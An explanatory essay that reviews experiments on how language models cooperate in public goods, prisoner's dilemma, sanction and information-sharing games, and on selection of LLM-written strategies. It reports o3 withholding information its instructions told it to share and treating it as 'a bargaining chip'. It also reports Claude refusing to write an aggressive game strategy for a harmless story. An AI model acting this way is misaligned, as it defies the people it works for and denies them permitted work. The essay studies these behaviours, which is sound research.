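In 2012, David Rand and colleagues reported that people who decided quickly in a public goods game gave more than people who took their time, a finding that researchers still dispute. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, looked for the same pattern in language models. In their four-player public goods game, each player contributes either 100 points or nothing, and the pot doubles. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player either keeps 100 points or gives them to the partner, who receives 200. They ran each game 100 times with four pairs of models. These are the numbers of cooperative choices:

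| Model without extended reasoning / with it | Prisoner's dilemma, without | With | Public goods, without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 | 16 | 96 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 | 3 | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 3 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off / on | 100 | 96 | 99 | 93 |

In both games, a player earns more by keeping the points, whatever the others do, and o1 usually made this selfish choice. DeepSeek-V3, which did not use extended reasoning, made it even more often than o1 in the prisoner's dilemma. The six more recent models that Tewolde and colleagues tested all defected in single rounds, with or without extended reasoning.

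Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the only entry in which both columns come from the same model. Turning on its extended thinking lowered cooperation by 4 and 6 points. The gaps between the two OpenAI models and between the two Google models range from 76 to 98 points. Because the release dates are close, Li and Shirado assume that the models in each pair share most of their training, but GPT-4o and o1 came out seven months apart.

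GPT-4o also contributed less in the public goods game when asked to write out its reasoning in a set number of steps before choosing. Its contributions fell by about 60% with five or six steps, and with 15 steps it contributed in 33% of trials instead of 96%. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again had a similar effect, though the model may also have taken this request as a hint that its first answer was wrong.

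One of GPT-4o's five-step analyses ended with a step about ensuring self-interest. The prompt included the rules and a note that strategies, trust and future interaction were uncertain, but no instruction to pursue self-interest. GPT-4o seems to have added that goal itself once it began to treat the choice as a problem to solve.

Li and Shirado also gave the models chances to punish. In one game, a player gains 30 points by making a bystander lose 50, and the model can give up 6 points to take 30 from that player. GPT-4o punished the player in 98 of 100 trials and o1 in 59. In a second game, where the model itself had given points and received nothing back, GPT-4o punished only 13 times and o1 4 times. Google's reasoning model also punished less than its counterpart in both games, but DeepSeek-R1 punished slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 in the bystander game. Reasoning therefore had a less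 consistent effect on punishment than on giving.

### How a free-rider gains while its group loses

Li and Shirado then put GPT-4o and o1 together in groups of four for ten rounds of the public goods game, with 100 runs for each mix. They did not tell the models how many rounds there would be, and after each round they told them everyone's choice.

The arithmetic of the first round explains most of what followed. In the evenly mixed groups, GPT-4o began by contributing 95% of the time and o1 20%. If they started at those rates in every mix, each agent could expect these points:

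| Group | Each GPT-4o agent | Each o1 agent | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 GPT-4o | 195 | – | 195 |
| 3 GPT-4o, 1 o1 | 157.5 | 232.5 | 176.25 |
| 2 GPT-4o, 2 o1 | 120 | 195 | 157.5 |
| 1 GPT-4o, 3 o1 | 82.5 | 157.5 | 138.75 |
| 4 o1 | – | 120 | 120 |

Everyone receives the same share of the pot, but o1 more often keeps its own 100 points, so on average it finishes 75 points ahead of any GPT-4o agent in its group. Replacing one GPT-4o agent with o1 raises that seat's payoff by 37.5 points, whatever models fill the other seats, but lowers the group's total by 75. If four companies each chose a model for one seat, they would face a social dilemma. Each would earn more by choosing o1, but if all four did, each would end with 120 points instead of the 195 they would get if all chose GPT-4o.

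GPT-4o's contributions declined over the rounds, and declined faster in groups with more o1 agents. The o1 agents contributed somewhat more in mixed groups than in all-o1 groups, where they contributed only about 20% of the time throughout. Even so, cooperation in the evenly mixed groups settled below 50%. The o1 agents continued to earn more than their GPT-4o groupmates.

Li and Shirado report average earnings of 3,932 points for all-GPT-4o groups and 740 for all-o1 groups. These figures seem to measure how much more a group earned than it would have by contributing nothing, which is at most 4 players × 100 points × 10 rounds = 4,000. They cannot be total earnings, because a single player who kept 100 points in every round would have 1,000. If so, the GPT-4o groups contributed about 98% of their points and the o1 groups 18.5%, close to what the researchers observed. The GPT-4o groups would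 then have finished with about 1.7 times as many points as the o1 groups, a smaller difference than the reported earnings suggest.

Self-interest explains o1's behaviour in a single round better than its behaviour over ten. If all four o1 agents had learned to contribute, each would have earned 200 points per round. The prospect of playing again with the same group gave them at least some self-interested reason to try contributing.

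### A group with sanctions or a group without

Punishment might solve the problem if agents are willing to submit to it. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted a 2006 experiment in which people chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent picked a group and contributed up to 20 tokens to that group's pot, which the program multiplied by 1.6 and split among the members. Agents also had another 20 tokens, and in the group with sanctions, a member could spend one of these to give another member one token or take three away.

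If all seven agents join the same group, a contributed token returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to its owner. An agent that withholds all 20 tokens therefore gains about 15.4. The other six can cancel that gain if each spends just one punishment token, because those six tokens together remove 18 from the agent.

Full contribution without punishment gives each agent 52 tokens a round, and no contribution gives 40. More generally, agents average 40 plus 0.6 times the mean contribution, minus whatever punishment destroys. Rewards only move tokens around. The last column below applies that formula to the published results:

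| Model | Mean contribution | Choices of the group with sanctions | Earnings per round | Implied loss to punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 46.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 41.4 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 45.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 48.1 | 0.2 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 37.0 | 10.6 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 41.5 | 5.2 |
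| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 43.7 | 1.9 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 43.5 | 2.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 39.8 | 3.4 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sort the models' behaviour into four patterns. The four ordinary models, at the top of the table, reached and sustained high contributions. Contributions by o1-mini, a small reasoning model, fell towards zero as it left the group with sanctions. At low and medium reasoning effort, o3-mini kept contributing about 10 tokens whatever happened. At high effort it switched back and forth between cooperation and defection, as did o1-preview.

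The people in the 2006 experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average and punished more often than they rewarded. Every model rewarded more often than it punished. Llama 3.3 matched the human contributions while punishing about once for every 17 rewards.

Models that contributed more sometimes earned less. GPT-4o mini contributed far more than o1-preview but earned less, because its agents lost so much through punishment. At high effort, o3-mini contributed the most of any reasoning model but earned the least of all nine entries, less than agents would earn by contributing nothing and never punishing one another.

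The three o3-mini entries are also the only ones that vary reasoning in a single model, and contributions rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens as reasoning effort increased. This trend is the opposite of what the paper's title suggests, but it is tentative because the high-effort figure comes from one run, as does o1-preview's. The ordinary models also deliberated, since the prompts required a written reason with every decision and the prompt for choosing a group asked all the models to reason deeply. Llama 3.3 reasoned this way for 15 rounds and remained the most generous.

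Self-interest also doesn't fully explain o1-mini's behavior. Raising the multiplier from 1.6 to 2.5 meant that contributors lost less on each token they gave, yet o1-mini's average contribution fell from 5.4 tokens to 1.4. Describing the game as a community project reduced its share of free-riding decisions from 69% to 46%. The researchers ran each variation only once, and neither made much difference to Llama 3.3.

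### Longer records

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that lengthening the record of past play beyond a few rounds often made cooperation harder to sustain, even though players must know about past behaviour to reward or punish it. They had copies of seven open models play one another for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each. The prompt included that chance, an instruction to seek the highest long-run total, and a record of between 0 and 80 past rounds. They ran each setting three times.

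The games were a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, two cooperators receive 10 points each and two defectors receive 4 each. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5 points. Both receive the lower claim, and if the claims differ, the player who claimed less also takes 2 points from the other. If both claim 5, each receives 5, but a player who claims 4 against a claim of 5 receives 6. Liu and colleagues counted only a claim of 5 as cooperation.

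In one version, the prompt asked the models to write brief reasoning before they chose. In the other, it asked only for the move. Averaged over the seven models, the published cooperation rates are:

| Game | No record: reasoning / none | 2 rounds: reasoning / none | 80 rounds: reasoning / none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 43% / 97% | 98% / 100% | 87% / 89% |
| Public goods | 14% / 49% | 78% / 75% | 51% / 56% |
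| Traveller's dilemma | 31% / 57% | 74% / 64% | 39% / 57% |
| Trust game | 4% / 3% | 58% / 62% | 23% / 40% |
| All four | 23% / 52% | 77% / 75% | 50% / 60% |

When players can't see past rounds, they can't respond to a defection, so a selfish player has no reason to cooperate even in a very long game. Reasoning made the models defect much more often in this condition, much as Li and Shirado found in single rounds. When the models could see two past rounds, reasoning made almost no difference on average. When they could see 80, cooperation fell both with and without reasoning, and it fell further with reasoning.

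The averages combine very different results across models and games. With reasoning on, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma whenever it could see past rounds. In the trust game, its cooperation rate dropped from 92.7% with two rounds in view to 7.3% with 80. Llama 3.3 almost always cooperated in the other three games, but its rate in the trust game fell from 50.8% to 6.9%.

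Liu and colleagues classify 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game as "cursed" and the other ten as "immune", but the distinction is less clear than these labels suggest. Mistral 7B counts as cursed in the trust game, although its cooperation rate fell by only 3 points between two rounds and 80. In the same game, Qwen2.5-Coder's rate dipped to 90.2% at ten rounds, and the model is still classified as immune, which is supposed to require at least 95%.

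Some models cooperated more when they were asked for only a move, without written reasoning. Shown 80 past rounds, Llama 3.3 cooperated in every round of the trust game, and Qwen2.5-Coder cooperated 85.2% of the time in the traveller's dilemma, compared with 8.0% when it wrote out its reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B still cooperated less with a longer history. Its rate in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 99.1% with one past round to 25.3% with 80, while Google's Gemma 3 12B stayed at 100%. OpenAI built the GPT-OSS models to reason before they answer, so they may have reasoned even when asked for only a move.

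With 80 rounds in view, reasoning was associated with less cooperation in 17 of the 28 combinations, more in four and the same amount in seven. It helped Gemma, which contributed to the public good in 53% of decisions with reasoning at that length and never without it.

The results without reasoning look wrong for models shown three past rounds. Gemma contributed 79.2% of the time with this history length, compared with 0% at every other length, and several models contributed at close to their rates with reasoning. Some of these runs may have used the wrong prompt. The averages above exclude them.

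### Why a long record might hurt

According to Liu and colleagues, a long record keeps old defections visible to the model and shifts its reasoning away from the potential gains of future cooperation. To illustrate the effect of length, suppose two players each cooperate only half the time whenever they can see a past defection. Both must cooperate twice in a row to clear a two-round record, which has a 1 in 16 chance. The chance falls to 1 in 1,024 for a five-round record, and with 80 rounds they will practically never recover.

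Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of the record mattered or just its length. In the trust game, they replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, although the prompt was as long as before. This rules out long text as the main cause of the drop in cooperation. It is weaker evidence that the models' reasoning is faulty, because any player who reciprocates cooperation would cooperate more after reading such a record.

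Liu and colleagues counted forward-looking words, such as "future" and "reputation", and backward-looking words in more than 378,000 pieces of written reasoning. Forward-looking words made up about half of the total in the combinations where cooperation held up, and about a third in the others. This gives some support to the idea that the models stop looking ahead. But players stuck in mutual defection have less cooperation to write about, so the wording could be a result of the breakdown.

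To test whether forward-looking reasoning causes cooperation, the researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B on forward-looking passages of reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds in view, its cooperation rate in that game rose from 50% to nearly 100%. It also rose from 35% to 100% in the trust game and from 17% to 96% in the traveller's dilemma, neither of which appeared in the fine-tuning data.

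The training clearly changed how the model tends to behave. It is harder to tell whether foresight caused the change, because 98% of the selected passages ended in a decision to cooperate, and Mistral may simply have learned to argue for cooperation. Self-play can't settle this, because a model that looks ahead and a model that cooperates with anybody produce the same perfect record.

### Withholding help that costs nothing

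In all of these games, a player may gain something by defecting. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removes that incentive. Helpers lose nothing by helping and are instructed to help, so the experiment is not a social dilemma in the usual sense.

Ten copies of a model work for an imaginary company for 20 rounds. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four pieces of information that other agents may hold. A public directory lists which agents hold each piece. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks any number of times. An agent keeps any piece it sends. Every agent is prompted to maximise the revenue of the whole system and to cooperate.

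A simple program that requests everything it needs, answers every request and submits immediately completes about 204 tasks. OpenAI's o3 completed 34, or 17% of that, while the smaller and older o3-mini completed 50%.

A group can fail because its agents won't share or because they don't ask and submit properly. Yadav and colleagues separated the two by automating half of the exchange at a time. In one condition, the program requested every missing piece from every agent that held it, and the models decided whether to answer. A low score there should indicate unwillingness. In the other, the program answered every request truthfully, and the models only had to ask and submit. A low score there should indicate inability. The researchers also searched the agents' private notes for phrases about withholding information or using it as leverage. Scores are percentages of the simple program's total:

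| Model | Ordinary game | Requests automated | Answers automated | Notes about withholding or leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 0% |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 | 2.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 | 0.1% |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 | 39.3% |
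| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 | 0.3% |

The evidence of unwillingness is strongest for o3. It did almost perfectly when the program answered for it and very badly when it had to answer other agents itself. In one note, it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". When Yadav and colleagues paid senders $1,000, a tenth of a task's value, for each piece they shared, o3's output nearly tripled to 100 tasks. Poor execution also contributed, because in the ordinary game o3 submitted only 45% of the tasks for which it already had every piece it needed. Bargaining may also have served o3's own interests. An agent loses nothing by sending a piece, but if it expects others to trade, it might get something in return.

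Yadav and colleagues put o3-mini in the same category, much less convincingly. Automating its requests should have made the job easier, but its score fell from 50.4 to 17.2. A model that refuses to share would also have refused in the ordinary game, where o3-mini answered 94.6% of requests according to the main results. With automated requests it still answered 76.5%, but it submitted only 61% of the tasks it could have completed, down from 95%. Its notes hardly ever mention withholding. The large number of automatic messages may have confused it.

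GPT-5 mini's low cooperation seems to reflect both reluctance and a failure to understand what to do. It answered fewer than half of the requests in the ordinary game, which suggests reluctance. But a three-line instruction to request, send and submit doubled its output, while payment for sharing raised it by 75%. If it had understood the task and declined to share, the instruction should have helped less than the payment.

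Scores in this experiment were almost unrelated to the models' rankings in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better. The experiment tested only eight models, so a moderate relationship in either direction is still possible. It also gives little reason to think that reasoning in general lowers scores, because the best scorer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is a reasoning model and the worst, GPT-4.1 mini, is not.

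### The same model with more and less reasoning

The main results from varying the amount of reasoning within a single model are:

| Model | How reasoning varied | Game | Cooperation with less | With more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 or 15 written steps | Public goods, single round | 96% | 33% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Extended thinking off or on | Public goods, single round | 99% | 93% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Extended thinking off or on | Prisoner's dilemma, single round | 100% | 96% |
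| o3-mini | Low or high effort | Public goods with sanctions, share of tokens given | 46% | 63% |
| Seven open models | Move alone or written reasoning | Four games, no record | 52% | 23% |
| Seven open models | Move alone or written reasoning | Four games, 2 past rounds | 75% | 77% |
| Seven open models | Move alone or written reasoning | Four games, 80 past rounds | 60% | 50% |

Much of this evidence fits the idea that reasoning helps a model find the move that earns it the most. Cooperation declines most clearly in single rounds and in games without a record, where defecting always earns more. The donor game also fits, since reasoning made DeepSeek-V3.1 slightly more generous only when gossip made giving worthwhile. On this account, reasoning makes a model more responsive to the rules, and many experiments used rules that reward defection.

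The account fails when there is nothing to gain from defecting. It cannot easily explain why o3 held back information that its instructions told it to share, or why cooperation collapsed in long games.

Training may be part of the explanation. Li and Shirado suggest that reasoning techniques carry over a competitive bias from programs built to win at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. The effect could also be more direct, because developers train reasoning models largely on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and usually score each attempt by itself, with no partner whose result counts. Either influence might lead a model to treat colleagues as rivals. But none of the four experiments varied this kind of training while holding the rest of a model constant. GPT-4o became less cooperative after only a change of prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Pro shared freely even though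 it is also a reasoning model.

Differences between the models other than reasoning may explain much of the largest gaps in Li and Shirado's results. Switching reasoning on or off in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the only model they tested with a built-in switch, changed cooperation by a few points, while the OpenAI and Google pairs differed by more than 75. Across larger collections of models, reasoning also has only a weak effect on cooperation compared with which company developed the model. GPT-4o's drop in cooperation from 96% to 33% shows that deliberation alone can have a large effect, but this result comes from one older model following scripted steps.

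The result from the trust game with 80 past rounds is the hardest to explain as better calculation. Llama 3.3 had instructions to maximise its long-run total and a 99% chance of another round, yet it earned only 4.7 points a round when it reasoned first, compared with 10 when it answered directly.

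## What happens when successful strategies are copied

A model that sustains cooperation among copies of itself may still fall out of use. A company that picks a model to negotiate for it sees how much the model earns, but not how much others lose. In Li and Shirado's public goods game, such a company would choose o1 over GPT-4o, even though this would leave the group worse off. If other buyers do the same, they will copy the strategies that earn more and drop the others, a process called selection.

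Selection can change behaviour even if no agent intends it. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* describes populations of 20 agents that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their standing instructions. Each agent received 100 units of currency for any answer to an arithmetic problem. In one market, it also paid one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) it wrote. The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent with one whose instructions were a reworded copy of a profitable agent's. Over 25 rounds, accuracy in this market fell from 37% to 10%, although agents received no extra payment for wrong answers and did not know the payment rule. Shorter answers cost less but were more often wrong. When the researchers replaced agents at random instead, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, so rewording alone cannot explain the fall.

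The donor games with successive generations and the short-match tournament that Gemini 2.5 Flash took over also involved selection, but the researchers ran each version only once or a few times. It is practical to repeat the process hundreds of times if the models write their strategies in advance and a computer plays them.

### Strategies written in advance

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Richard Willis's group had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, and GPT-4o turned all of them into code. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each agent was aggressive, cooperative or neutral, and for each match it drew one of the 25 strategies of its type at random.

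The group asked for strategies in three ways. The direct prompt described the game and asked for a strategy. The self-critique version also asked the model to list weaknesses in its strategy and rewrite it. The story version described a situation such as a trade negotiation without game theory terms, then later asked the model to adapt its plan to the game. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for an early story about academic researchers who could share or hide their findings, so the group changed the setting to commercial engineering.

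The cooperative and neutral strategies mostly opened with cooperation and then played roughly like tit-for-tat. The aggressive ones usually opened with defection. With the direct prompt, the average points per round were:

| Strategy | Against aggressive | Against cooperative | Against neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, aggressive | 1.81 | 2.09 | 2.26 |
| GPT-4o, cooperative | 1.55 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
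| GPT-4o, neutral | 1.55 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, aggressive | 1.56 | 1.42 | 1.44 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cooperative | 1.41 | 2.99 | 2.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neutral | 1.47 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

GPT-4o's aggressive strategies outscored their cooperative opponents, 2.09 to 1.55. But a cooperative strategy would have scored 3.00 against the same opponents, because they would not have retaliated. Aggression was the better choice only against other aggressive strategies, where it scored 1.81 and cooperation scored 1.55.

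### One step of a Moran process

To see which type would spread, Willis's group used a Moran process, which the statistician Patrick Moran proposed in 1958 as a model of genes in a small population. It repeats three operations:

1. Every player plays a match against every other player, and its total score becomes its fitness.
2. The program picks one player to copy, with a probability proportional to fitness.
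3. The copy replaces a player picked at random, whatever that player's score.

The process stops when all the players are of one type. A type that has disappeared cannot return.

Take a population of 12 with four GPT-4o agents of each type. An aggressive agent meets three other aggressive agents, four cooperative ones and four neutral ones, so its fitness is

3 × 1.81 + 4 × 2.09 + 4 × 2.26 = 22.8.

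The same sum gives 27.2 for a cooperative agent and 27.1 for a neutral one. The next copy therefore has a 29.6% chance of being aggressive, compared with 33.3% if scores made no difference. The number of aggressive agents rises if the program copies one and removes an agent of another type, which has a 0.296 × 2/3, or about 20%, chance of happening. It falls if the program copies an agent of another type and removes an aggressive one, which has a 0.704 × 1/3, or about 23%, chance. Otherwise it stays the same. In such a small population, selection affects the result only slightly compared with chance, so the researchers have to run the process many times.

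Researchers can also weaken the bias deliberately. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) defines fitness as 1 − ε + επ, where π is the payoff and ε is the intensity of selection. At ε = 0 every player is equally likely to be copied, and at ε = 1 only payoffs count, as in the calculation above.

If scores made no difference, each type would take over in proportion to its starting share. Aggressive agents that start as 4 of 12 would win 33% of runs, and those that start as 8 of 12 would win 67%. Willis's group ran each condition 100 times. Aggressive agents took over in these percentages of runs:

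| Model and prompt | Start with 4 of 12 | 4 of 12, with errors | Start with 8 of 12 | 8 of 12, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct | 14 | 16 | 66 | 59 |
| GPT-4o, self-critique | 19 | 28 | 49 | 63 |
| GPT-4o, story | 13 | 23 | 35 | 60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct | 4 | 15 | 36 | 41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, self-critique | 16 | 37 | 50 | 60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, story | 14 | 17 | 41 | 61 |
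| Chance alone | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |

Aggression was at a disadvantage in most conditions and never did clearly better than chance. The payoffs explain GPT-4o's 66% with the direct prompt. When eight of the 12 agents are aggressive, aggressive and neutral agents have a fitness of 21.37 and cooperative agents 21.38, so which type spreads depends on chance. If a few more agents become aggressive, aggressive agents earn the most and their lead grows.

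All 12 agents in a population ran strategies from the same model, so the winning type is an instruction rather than a model. These results cannot show whether GPT-4o would displace Claude or the reverse.

### What self-critique and errors changed

Self-critique made aggressive strategies more successful, which Willis's group calls potentially dangerous because it narrows the advantage of cooperating. However, these strategies improved by becoming less aggressive. After self-critique, two of GPT-4o's aggressive strategies earned 2.20 points a round against each other, up from 1.81, so a takeover by such agents does less harm.

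The average payoff at the end of a run is what each type earns among its own kind, weighted by how often that type took over. When GPT-4o's types start in equal numbers, this average is 2.83 points a round with both the direct prompt and self-critique. When aggressive strategies start in the majority, self-critique raises it from about 2.2 to 2.6. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, starting with equal numbers, self-critique lowers it from 2.93 to 2.58, mostly because the revised cooperative and neutral strategies cooperated less with one another. Improvements in its aggressive strategies contributed little to the fall.

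When each move had a 10% chance of being switched to the other one by error, aggressive takeovers became more common in all but one condition. Willis's group suggests that errors help aggressive agents by disguising deliberate defections as accidents. Judging by the payoffs, though, errors seem mainly to hurt the cooperators. In an evenly mixed Claude population with the direct prompt, errors hardly changed an aggressive agent's fitness (16.1 to 16.7) but lowered a cooperative agent's from 26.5 to 20.6. When two of Claude's cooperative strategies played each other, they earned 2.99 points a round without errors and 2.07 with them, because they retaliated against accidents. As the gap in fitness narrowed, the results moved closer to chance.

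Claude's cooperative strategies handled errors much better when they came from the story prompt, and still earned 2.51 points a round when playing each other. Thinking about trade partners may have made the model more likely to allow for accidents, much as GPT-4 became more forgiving when told that partners make mistakes.

### Four later models

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Google models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ran each Moran process 500 times. To summarise how well aggression pays, Zúñiga Bolívar divides the average payoff of the aggressive strategies against all three types by the average payoff of the cooperative ones. For GPT-5.4 Mini with the direct prompt, the ratio is

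(1.017 + 1.079 + 1.073)/(1.074 + 3.000 + 2.900) = 0.454.

Aggression thus earned less than half as much as cooperation. At a ratio of 1, the two would earn the same. The last three columns give the percentage of runs that aggressive agents won:

| Model and prompt | Payoff ratio | Start with 4 of 12 | Start with 8 of 12 | 8 of 12, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct | 0.605 | 2 | 12 | 60 |
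| Claude Sonnet 4.6, story | 0.673 | 5 | 32 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, self-critique | 0.913 | 23 | 59 | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, direct | 0.514 | 2 | 24 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, story | 0.822 | 24 | 65 | 77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, self-critique | 0.816 | 21 | 56 | 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, direct | 0.809 | 14 | 36 | 63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, story | 0.789 | 19 | 60 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, self-critique | 0.925 | 27 | 62 | 66 |
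| GPT-5.4 Mini, direct | 0.454 | 2 | 22 | 52 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, story | 0.825 | 12 | 46 | 66 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, self-critique | 0.577 | 4 | 28 | 60 |

The ratio never reached 1, and aggressive agents that started as a third of the population always won less than a third of runs. Self-critique raised the ratio for all four models, just as it had narrowed the gap in the original experiment.

The ratio gives equal weight to the three kinds of opponent, so it misses an important difference between Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini. With the story prompt, the two models have almost the same ratio, yet aggressive majorities took over in 65% of Gemini's runs and 46% of GPT's. Against an aggressive opponent, Gemini's aggressive strategies earned 1.29 points a round and its cooperative ones 0.99, so an aggressive majority tended to sustain itself. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies earned 1.98 against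 aggressive opponents and its cooperative ones earned 2.39, so a cooperator could do well even among aggressors.

The 77% for Gemini 2.5 Flash comes from the hardest condition, which had an aggressive majority and random errors. Chance alone would give 67%, so aggression had a real but modest advantage there. Zúñiga Bolívar writes that two of the 12 combinations of model and prompt went above 67% in this condition, but the results table contains a third, Gemini 3.1 Pro with the story prompt at 70%.

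Zúñiga Bolívar also reports that cooperative agents won more runs than either other type in ten of the 12 balanced conditions without errors, but four of the ten leads over neutral agents were only one or two percentage points. Cooperative and neutral strategies usually cooperate with each other, so once the aggressive agents are gone, the two types earn nearly the same and chance determines which type wins. The more important result is that aggressive agents won at most 27% of these runs.

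A later experiment confirms that the number of conditions led by cooperative agents can change easily. In the first follow-up, each developer's own model turned its strategies into code, so differences between models could have come from how well they program. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Not a Monolith*, had GPT-5.4 Mini code the strategies from four Chinese models. Cooperative agents led in six of 12 balanced conditions, and in nine after DeepSeek V4 rewrote the code for about a tenth of the strategies. With the direct prompt, the share of runs won by aggressive agents changed by at most four percentage points for any model. *Not a Monolith* says the original experiment had the same programming problem, but Willis's group had used GPT-4o to code both models' strategies.

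### One step of imitation

Willis's group later moved from pairs to crowds and let successful models spread as well as successful instructions. In this version, agents imitate one another. An agent compares its payoff with that of another agent and may switch to the other's strategy. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, give a standard formula for the probability of switching:

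1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)).

Here Δ is how much more the other agent earned, and β sets how strongly agents respond to the difference. If β is 0, the agent switches half the time regardless of payoffs. If β is very large, it almost always copies an agent that earned more and almost never copies one that earned less.

Suppose six players can each keep 1 point or contribute it to a pot that doubles and is shared equally. If three contribute, the contributors end with 1 point each and the free-riders with 2. With β = 1, a contributor who looks at a free-rider has a 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or 73%, chance of switching, while a free-rider who looks at a contributor has a 27% chance. Free-riding therefore tends to spread, even though everyone would earn 2 points if all contributed and only 1 if nobody did.

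A Moran process involves no such comparison. The program copies one player and removes another, and neither player makes a decision. In both procedures, though, a strategy spreads by earning more than the others around it, regardless of its effect on the group's total payoff.

### From pairs to crowds

The group's crowd experiments used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, in groups of up to 256 agents. Each model wrote strategies under "collective" instructions, such as to be altruistic or prosocial, and "selfish" ones, such as to be opportunistic. The model then turned these strategies into code. After each round, a strategy could use the number of other agents who had cooperated, but not their identities.

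The agents played three games, the first of which was a public goods game like the one above. The second was a collective-risk game, in which everyone faced a loss that the group could avert only if enough members contributed. In the third, agents drew on a common pool that regrew from what they left in it, and taking less counted as cooperating while taking more counted as defecting. Strategies in this game could adjust to the size of the pool. For example, Claude's selfish strategies often took less in later rounds, probably because heavy use had depleted the pool.

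For the imitation runs, the program repeatedly sorted the agents into random groups of 4 or 64, and agents could then copy both the model and the instruction of others who had earned more. The group measured welfare on a scale from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%). The final levels were:

| Strength of imitation | Group size | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
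| Standard (β = 1) | 4 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| Standard (β = 1) | 64 | 4% | 23% | 15% |
| Weak (β = 0.25) | 4 | 71% | 67% | 83% |
| Weak (β = 0.25) | 64 | 19% | 26% | 24% |
| Strong (β = 4) | 4 | 49% | 56% | 94% |
| Strong (β = 4) | 64 | 1% | 24% | 8% |

Large groups ended far worse in every game, however strong the imitation was. Letting each agent play 16 games instead of 4 before anyone copied barely changed the results.

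In a large group, an agent bears little of the damage it does. In the GovSim lake, where the remaining fish double each month, an extra ton caught now removes two tons from next month's stock. Split equally, that loss is half a ton per agent in a group of four, but only about 0.03 tons in a group of 64. Even a selfish agent may therefore limit its catch in the small group.

The composition of groups matters too. If half of all agents are collective, an average of one in 16 randomly formed groups of four will consist entirely of collective agents. Such a group does well, and others copy its members. Biologists call this group selection. In groups of 64, the number of collective agents will usually be between 24 and 40, so the groups are similar mixtures and no purely collective group stands out.

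Being grouped with cooperators by chance is not enough to make cooperation spread, because a selfish agent is just as likely as a cooperative one to land among three cooperators, and it then earns more than they do. Cooperators become more common only if selfish behaviour also lowers the selfish agent's own earnings, by shrinking the shared stock or provoking retaliation.

Small groups did not always preserve collective agents. With strong imitation in the common-pool game, only 12% of the final agents in groups of four had collective instructions, yet welfare reached 94%. Most of the agents (87%) ran selfish strategies from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which evidently managed the stock well. High welfare here depended on selfish agents having a reason to show restraint.

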